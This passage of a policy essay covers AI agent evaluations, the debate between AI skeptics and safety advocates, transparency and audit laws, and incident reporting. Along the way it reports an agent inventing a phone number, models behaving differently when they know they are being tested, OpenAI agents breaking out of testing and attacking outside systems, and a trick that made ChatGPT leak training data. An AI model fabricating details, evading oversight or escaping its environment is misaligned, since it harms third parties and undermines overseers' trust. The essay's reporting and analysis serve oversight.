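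The consistency score may make progress look slower than it is. An agent that fails a task five times out of five scores 1. If its successor solves the task three times out of five, the score falls to 0.04, although the successor is more useful. Some of the flat trend could come from agents that used to fail every time and now sometimes succeed. That wouldn't explain why agents still fail when a request is reworded. The researchers also caution that they used only two sets of tasks and one software setup for each.

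These results are more direct evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption than METR's results are against it. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten can be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but may be unacceptable if nobody does. The results are less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can often fail many times and still succeed.

### What agents can do at their best

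To plan ahead, governments also need to know what an agent can do under favorable conditions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) write in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring, can overstate or understate this. If a developer trains a model on tasks much like those in the test, the score exaggerates what the model can do elsewhere. An agent that could do the work may also receive no credit because it gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

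Their alternative is to give an agent one long task in the real world, let people remove obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and read the logs closely. They call this an open-world evaluation and started a project, CRUX, to run such evaluations regularly.

In the first CRUX test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and only once because the agent lost track of login details it already had.

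The logs contained details that a simple record of success would have left out. When a form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking. The app had a sound switch that did nothing. The test cost about $1,000, but development and submission accounted for only $25. The agent spent almost all the rest checking whether Apple had replied, and partway through it found a cheaper way to check, unprompted.

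A single run can't show how often an agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues say that tests like this can't rank models. But one run was enough for a useful warning. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing, because anyone who can automate one submission can probably automate thousands. The episode also shows that skeptics of rapid transformation can publish evidence that AI is more capable than benchmarks suggest.

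### Whether agents can do AI research

No capability matters more to the dispute than AI research itself, on which the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* depends.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their coauthors, was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other, from a group that included researchers in Toronto, was how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike the data it was built for.

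Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and additional computing power for experiments. The graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both scores meant rejection.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Their initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer rejected draft after draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their credits unspent. When the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days,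 but its research had many of the same weaknesses.

Before the experiment, the team asked twelve specialist collaborators how likely a paper was to earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30 percent. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors, which didn't happen.

Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. Releasing the reviews and logs partly addresses both concerns. The reviews leave little doubt that the papers were bad, but it is much less clear what this implies for the future.

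AI companies may not need agents that can do open-ended research. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks where a computer can score each attempt, such as speeding up the training of small language models. If enough of AI development consists of such tasks, agents could accelerate it even if they can't write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development these tasks make up.

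Another reason is that the AI reviewer noticed many of the flaws the human graders considered most serious. A developer with a reliable automatic judge of research could use it to train AI systems to do better research, perhaps quickly. But both papers deserved rejection, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether the reviewer recognizes good research or would reject everything.

The team plans to test newer models, although Anthropic deliberately limited the ability of one of them, Fable 5, to do advanced AI research. Failure in two attempts shows only that those models fell short with the tools they had. One clear success would give governments more information, because it would prove that the task can be done.

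### Testing for danger

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before their release. Such a test can establish that a model is able to do something harmful under test conditions, but not that criminals will use it that way, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want research on attackers too. A model that fails the test may still have the capability if the testers had too little time, too little access or the wrong tools.

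Testing whether a model will behave well when it could do harm is harder still. Some models can recognize that they are being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, reasoning that an agent that completes a task has shown it can do so whether or not it knows about the test. That reasoning doesn't apply to good behavior, since a model might behave well only because it knows that people are watching. The Princeton group's studies report some misconduct, such as the invented phone number, but they provide little evidence about whether a very capable system would resist human control. That is the safety advocates' main worry, and neither camp has a measurement of it that could convince the other.

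The *International AI Safety Report* assesses evidence that others have produced. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and 96 experts wrote its January 2025 edition with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. They found that AI was already contributing to scams, fake sexual images, biased decisions and violations of privacy. They found only partial evidence for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control, and experts disagreed widely about what to expect from these risks. Legislators can use a synthesis like this to see which harms are no longer in serious dispute, but it can't supply the missing evidence about the others.

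### When the demand for evidence causes delay

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that a demand for evidence can easily become a reason to do nothing. They place Narayanan and Kapoor in a broad coalition that wants strong evidence before governments commit themselves. The coalition also includes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar language for years to delay regulation.

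Beyond the charge of bad faith, Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure, and a model's openly hateful statements are much easier to detect than its subtler prejudices. A good safety record can also be misleading, because a system may work normally until it fails disastrously. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth.

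Industry's influence on research makes matters worse. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen coauthors of a 2024 article in favor of evidence-based AI policy had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. Narayanan was also a coauthor, but not one of the five. Companies can also overwhelm regulators with technical material when regulators invite public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on proposed US rules, found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law than other commenters. An agency that wants good evidence therefore has reason to consider who supplies it.

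Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen process measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute for AI.

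Skeptics and safety advocates now largely agree on process rules. Narayanan and Kapoor called for evidence-seeking policies two months later, and by that summer Narayanan and other supporters of evidence-based policy were urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms and protect independent researchers. Lawmakers can have evidence of a risk before anyone is harmed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes modeling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience among the kinds of evidence they should use.

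The two sides still disagree about whether to impose substantive restrictions in the meantime. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the government waits for evidence, and that in a superintelligence world the evidence comes too late for licensing to help. Someone who puts the probability of superintelligence at 0.3 would still rather wait, with an expected payoff of 2.1, than require licenses now, with a payoff of −1. Someone who puts it at 0.6 would rather require licenses now, with an expected payoff of 2, than wait, with a payoff of 1.2. Both want the research, but when the evidence might come too late, the decision to wait for it depends on the probability of superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate.

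Lawmakers could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which findings would lead to which measures, as governments already do in some areas of economic and disaster policy. People who disagree about when or whether agents will be able to do original AI research might still agree on what a government should do if independent graders began accepting the agents' papers. They would have to settle the details before knowing the result, and they would need information that only the AI companies have today.

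## Transparency and outside scrutiny of AI developers

AI companies hold much of the evidence governments need about AI. Their employees know which tests a model failed before its release and what customers do with it, but outsiders mostly have to trust the company's account. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for anyone to verify their claims easily or to assign liability when something goes wrong.

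Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all endorse five measures that would make AI companies easier to check: published safety practices, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbors for outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. But the two camps want different information, and a company could fully answer one camp's questions while revealing almost nothing about the other's. Skeptics mainly want to know how people use AI and whom it harms, while safety advocates want to know about dangerous capabilities, what companies do with models they haven't released, and how much AI research the companies have automated.

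### Published safety practices

If a company never publishes its safety rules, it can quietly relax them when a competitor gets ahead. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes that harder. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States and a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047.

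SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

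The law lets each company write its own safety framework instead of setting a standard. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This approach fits Narayanan and Kapoor's principles well, because it restricts nobody's research on the basis of a disputed forecast. It is less satisfying for safety advocates, because a company that promises little can comply easily. Still, a company now breaks the law if it breaks its published promises or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

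"Catastrophic risk" here means only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

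The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI model the law covers. In effect, this writes marginal risk into the statute and sets a sensible baseline for it. A developer can point to a textbook or a website to show that its model adds little risk, but it can't point to last year's model. Comparing each model only with the previous one would miss small increases in risk that add up.

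SB 53 requires less public disclosure about models that stay inside the company. The public report is due when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to others. For internal use, a large developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The *AI 2027* team worries most about AI research that accelerates in secret, and in the joint statement in Asterisk both camps wanted news of rapid progress to reach the public quickly. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report how much of their research AI systems now do, so such news might reach only a few officials, and only as part of a risk assessment.

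Skeptics get even less of what they asked for. The public report has to list a model's intended uses, but a company need not disclose what people actually use the model for, or how often its filters fail to catch someone making fake sexual images. In a 2023 essay, *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed reports that would include this kind of information, modeled on social media companies' reports about harmful content. Companies have voluntarily disclosed little. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Kapoor coauthored, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and companies were especially secretive about how people used their models and with what effects. New questions and newly included companies may account for part of the fall, but they do not easily explain the secrecy about use.

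The skeptics have meanwhile broadened their own questions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit research organization that plans to measure progress toward automated AI research as well as specific benefits and harms. They want early warning if AI does begin to improve itself. Outside experiments can provide some of that warning, but outside researchers can test only the models they can access.

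### Audits and embedded evaluators

Publishing commitments does little good if nobody checks whether the company keeps them. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside evaluators but doesn't require it to use any.

California added two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405, which the governor signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The laws address the problem that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor, which lets a company hire a weak one and advertise the result.

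*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements and the criteria for choosing auditors. The agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical staff and is free of control by the company it assesses. An auditor may accept the market rate from that company, but not a fee that depends on the outcome. This rule prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but an auditor with harsh findings may still lose the client. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when they took fees from banks and gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities.

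No company has to hire an auditor. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A careful company has a modest incentive to get an audit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish both minimum standards of legal compliance and advanced safety standards, but the enacted law has no such commission.

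The camps have tended to disagree about what auditors should examine and when. Safety advocates think an audit at release may be too late, because a dangerous system could do harm or deceive its developers during training, so the joint statement calls for audits both during training and at the end. Narayanan and Kapoor used to focus mainly on what happens after release. They revised this position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), written after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and relied too much on companies to take basic precautions. They now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which would give auditors something to check besides the model.

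In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) similarly argues that talk of agents "going rogue" in the breach hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions it set. The company had given its agents considerable freedom to choose how to pursue a task. An evaluator who measured only how often the agents misbehaved would miss such decisions.

That kind of audit needs far more access than a tester gets from a public product. In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea and OpenAI promised to match it, with access comparable to that of employees. These evaluators could see unreleased models, internal incidents and the reasons for a decision to proceed. But evaluators who work inside a company for months might grow sympathetic to it, or soften their findings to keep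 their access.

Evaluators' access matters less if the company can suppress their results. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article, notes that Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without company editorial control, and that OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. The article still recommends setting firm rules before the first dispute. Evaluators would control their technical conclusions, while companies could correct errors and point out details that would help an attacker. A separate security expert would decide what to withhold, and the public version would record any serious disagreement. This is a good solution to a real conflict, because publishing a full account of how to make a model dangerous would itself be dangerous. But whoever appoints the expert would have considerable power.

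A company can also drop its pledge whenever it wants. By September 2026 OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make independent verification mandatory. For now, the embedded evaluators need the consent of the companies they evaluate.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know that their company ignored a warning that an auditor wouldn't know to ask about, but they can lose their jobs and a great deal of money by speaking out. When Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the news site Vox exposed it that May.

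SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from silencing or retaliating against certain employees who have concerns about safety or compliance. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual summary of the reports, without names.

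These rules reflect the law's origins. According to a California Legislature analysis, the law's sponsors were Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both campaign for AI safety, and Economic Security California Action, an economic advocacy group. The new protection covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would cover a researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons, but probably not a product manager who learned that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to harm themselves.

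Skeptics are especially concerned with protecting employees like Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who collected internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls and made it public in 2021. SB 53 doesn't cover someone in her position at an AI company, though she could use California's general whistleblower law to report a suspected crime or violation. But much harmful conduct is legal, especially with a new technology, and a company may conceal it because publicity would lead to regulation. Extending SB 53's protection to all employees and to serious harms of any size would serve both skeptics and safety advocates, since the engineer who first notices a dangerous capability may not be on the safety team.

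### Safe harbors for outside researchers

Outside researchers often find problems that a company missed or preferred not to study. To do so, they may have to make a chatbot break its rules, which many companies forbid in their terms of service. An automatic filter can't easily distinguish a researcher studying hate speech from a user trying to generate it, so the company may close the researcher's account halfway through a study. Some researchers also fear lawsuits under anti-hacking laws.

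In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to protect people who test AI systems, including by red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that work.

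The technical promise is harder to keep, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and his coauthors suggested that companies let universities or other independent bodies vet applicants. Companies could also explain suspensions and give researchers a fair way to appeal. Several companies already ran programs that gave selected researchers access, but a company that chooses the researchers can exclude critics it dislikes.

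A safe harbor allows researchers to look for flaws, but they also need somewhere to report them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group extended the proposal to flaw reporting. These flaws include ones that haven't hurt anyone yet. In 2023, for instance, researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal pieces of its training data, including people's contact details.

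The 2025 proposal borrows from software security, where companies have long invited strangers to report bugs and often pay for them. It has three parts:

- Researchers would use a standard form that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and describes who might be harmed, and they would follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Companies would run disclosure programs open to many kinds of flaws, with a safe harbor for those who report them. Existing programs often covered stolen passwords but not a model's harmful answers.
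- A shared center would pass reports to everyone affected. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who warns only one company leaves the rest exposed.

The group included Narayanan, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher who later brought the two camps together for their joint statement. Safe harbors impose little burden and restrict nobody, which probably explains why people with different forecasts support them.

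Safe harbors suit some investigations much better than others. Anyone with an account can test whether a released chatbot gives worse medical advice to poor people, which is the kind of question skeptics want answered. But a safe harbor doesn't give researchers access to usage records or to a model that exists only inside the company. Safety advocates need audits or embedded evaluators to study those. The camps may also differ about publication, because publishing usually makes a finding of bias more useful but doesn't do the same for a working method of extracting weapons advice.

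SB 53 and SB 813 both lack a safe harbor for outside researchers. Companies can grant one voluntarily, but researchers would then depend on the goodwill of the companies they are criticizing.

### Expertise in government

To be useful, disclosures must also go to people who can understand them. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to earthquakes and wildfires. If its staff can't tell a careful assessment from a superficial one, the summaries will accomplish little.

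In the joint statement, the two camps want governments to track both capabilities and diffusion, and to test models, especially where national security is involved. If a new model becomes good at finding flaws in common software, hospitals and banks may have to repair their systems before criminals get a similar model. The statement also gives officials the task of organizing such repairs, which no AI company can do alone but a government can do if it learns of the danger early.

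*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the Hugging Face breach by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Many of these investigators can compel a company to hand over documents, which voluntary auditors cannot do. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who focus on the model's behavior and neglect management's decisions could end up building the company's defense for it.

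The camps disagree more about where the experts should work. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "polycentricity", or several regulators, ideally in competition, instead of one in charge of everything. If one regulator misunderstands a technology or becomes too close to the industry, another may catch the error. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within a few years would have reason to prefer a single body with secure access to every leading laboratory and the authority to act quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore count hiring experts, but not polycentricity, as a no-regret policy.

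### What the laws require in December 2026

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. According to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026), developers were to start registering in November, before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

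The European Union's AI Act goes further. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation for regulators. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the company must test it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each systemic-risk model. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

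| Law | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Who checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Public safety framework, public report on each new model, confidential summaries on internal use | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, attorney general can seek penalties | Since January 1, 2026 |
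| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | Methods, funding sources and changes in governance | Government Operations Agency | From January 1, 2027, with designation rules due by January 1, 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Public safety protocols | Office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Public summary of training data, technical documents and risk information for regulators | European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

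All three governments also require developers to report serious incidents.

Europe gives its regulator more information than California does, but often gives the public less. Companies that sign the European code must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European design is better for safety advocates who want a capable regulator to see everything, while California's public documents are more useful to skeptics who rely on journalists and academics to discover harms.

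Computing thresholds remain a weakness. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a piece of text) and by the number of tokens in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, the base of the Chinese model that undermined SB 1047's cost threshold, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but can't make them itself.

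The White House accord is much weaker than any of these laws. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Those are reasonable commitments, and SB 53 doesn't require an external auditor. But the accord is voluntary, and *Profitable Panic*, an AI Central blog post skeptical of the alarm over recent incidents, notes that it has no enforcement mechanism. A company that ignored its auditor would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's disapproval.

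Congress could also replace some of the state rules. A draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, would set federal standards for publicly disclosing tests and override state law in that area. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that states would keep their whistleblower laws, and that the company would revise the draft to make clearer that states could also set standards for evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger and AI safety advocate Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the draft fell well short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as a condition for overriding the states.

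### The complaint about everyday harms

SB 53's thresholds would exclude most of the people AI has harmed so far. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* discusses the Hugging Face breach alongside the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after heavy use of a role-playing chatbot. Google and the chatbot's maker agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit over the death. Under the statute, neither one death nor a hiring program that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants counts as a catastrophic risk. The article, written by a legal scholar, proposes basing legal duties on the interests that AI can threaten, such as privacy and equality.

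A 2023 essay in Scientific American made this complaint before the laws existed, arguing that wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination were the real threat from AI and dismissing talk of extinction as hype. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's draft bill, which uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to decide when the government could block a model. Merchant sees the bill as the company's attempt to write its own rules.

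One reply is that lawmakers have dealt with everyday harms in other laws. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count almost 150 AI laws that American states enacted in 2025. Nearly every state now prohibits nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove such images after a complaint. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that policies work better when they identify a particular harm and whoever is best placed to prevent it. On that view, SB 53 is narrow for a good reason, and a legislature that passes it can still address hiring in a separate law.

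This is a fair answer to the charge that lawmakers have ignored everyday harms, but those other laws have more often been blocked or delayed. Federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii over free speech. Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in May 2024 but had still not put it into effect by March 2026. The EU covered both kinds of risk in one act, then postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The act's requirements for the most powerful models already apply. The amendments that delayed the high-risk rules did ban AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026.

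The reply also fails to address what skeptics most want from transparency. The TAKE IT DOWN Act can get an image removed, but it doesn't require an AI company to report how many such images its model produced. A hiring law may help an applicant who suspects discrimination, but most applicants never learn why a program rejected them. California could fill part of this gap without changing its catastrophe thresholds, by adding figures on actual use and known harms to the report that SB 53 already requires with each new model. The company would have to update those figures after release, since a model has few users on its first day.

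## Reporting and tracking AI incidents

The report a company publishes when it releases a model can't describe what goes wrong afterwards. Makers of medical devices have to tell regulators about serious failures as they happen. People in both camps want a similar duty for AI developers, but they disagree about which failures it should cover. That question became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems during internal training and testing. According to state officials, California's new incident law did not require OpenAI to report the best-known case.

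### What counts as an incident

The OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as an event in which the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard." Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents more broadly, to include events that "did or could have caused harm" to people, property or the environment.

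The choice of definition matters because AI can go wrong in at least four ways:

- Harm in use happens when an AI system hurts someone during its ordinary use. Epic's sepsis predictor did this when it missed patients who needed treatment.
- Misuse happens when a person deliberately uses AI to hurt others, for example by making fake sexual images of a classmate.
- A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't. A chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, and a pharmacist might notice in time.
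- An internal event happens inside a developer before release, such as a model leaving its test environment.

One event can belong to several of these categories. If a model leaves its test environment and damages another company's servers, that is both an internal event and a harm. The categories are still useful because they show who is likely to know what happened. A victim of fake images can usually complain to someone, but the pharmacist may be the only person who knows about the dangerous dose, and only the developer may know about an internal event. A system that relies on victims or journalists will therefore overlook most near misses and internal events.

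### What news reports leave out

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public record of these events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that its founders modeled it partly on a program that gives every known software flaw a single identifier. Editors similarly create one entry for each incident and attach the news stories about it. The database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports when *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyzed it.

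Narayanan and Kapoor value the database but object that its incidents come from news reports instead of research. Relying on news coverage could make a rare harm look more common than a widespread one. Suppose hiring software unfairly rejects 10,000 people in a year and journalists report one case in 2,000, while chatbots make 20 bizarre threats and journalists report half of them. The database would then contain five hiring cases and ten threats, although the unfair rejections were 500 times as common. If newspapers assigned twice as many reporters to AI the next year, the number of recorded incidents might double without any change in the harm.

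The AI Incident Database draws on news reports. In an analysis of journalism, its staff list political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes among the factors that could affect which incidents the press covers. The OECD also builds its monitor from news articles, but it is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and hopes to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

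*From Incidents to Insights* accepts that the database has fallen short of its original purpose of helping developers avoid repeating one another's failures. It argues that the database is still good for learning what happens after a failure, including how developers, victims and lawmakers respond. This defense is reasonable because newspapers usually report that a company apologized or that a victim sued, but seldom have access to the records that would explain why the system failed.

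### How a reporting system works

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "adverse event reporting requirements" as a no-regret policy, but say little about them. The term comes from medicine, and the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices are one example of such a requirement.

A manufacturer must file a report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, but only five working days if it must act quickly to prevent a serious danger to the public.

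The manufacturer then has to investigate the cause. The agency can ask for more information, inspect the factory and, if necessary, order a recall. It also publishes most of the reports in a searchable database, without patients' names. Researchers can search it for signs of a design flaw, such as a pump failure that a single hospital might treat as bad luck but that thirty hospitals have reported.

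Such a system has limits. The agency receives more than two million device reports a year, and many are incomplete. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the injury. The reports also can't show how often a device fails, because nobody knows how often people use it. Reports of AI incidents would have the same limits. A hundred dangerous answers would be alarming in a thousand medical conversations but much less so in a billion. Regulators would need figures on how many people use a model, which Narayanan and Kapoor have wanted companies to publish since 2023.

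Wei and Heim identify seven choices that the designers of an AI reporting system have to make:

- the system's policy goal;
- who submits and receives the reports;
- which types of incidents it covers;
- whether harm must already have happened;
- whether the law enforces reporting;
- whether reporters can stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report arrives.

These choices affect one another. A regulator that wants to learn from mistakes might promise not to punish people who report their own, but if the goal is to hold companies responsible, that promise could protect the people the regulator wants to investigate.

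AI agents also make incidents harder to investigate, because the developer usually has the records of what its agent did and why, while the victim sees only the damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish these records, including the engineers' instructions. That would help investigators, although companies would have to leave out details that could help another attacker.

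### Three incidents in 2026

The first of the three attacks affected RubyGems, a service that distributes free software written in the Ruby programming language. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* dates the first malicious uploads to May 5. More than 2,000 followed on May 11 and 12, and RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days. Security researchers noticed the attack at the time and were puzzled that the uploads collected documents British local governments had already made public.

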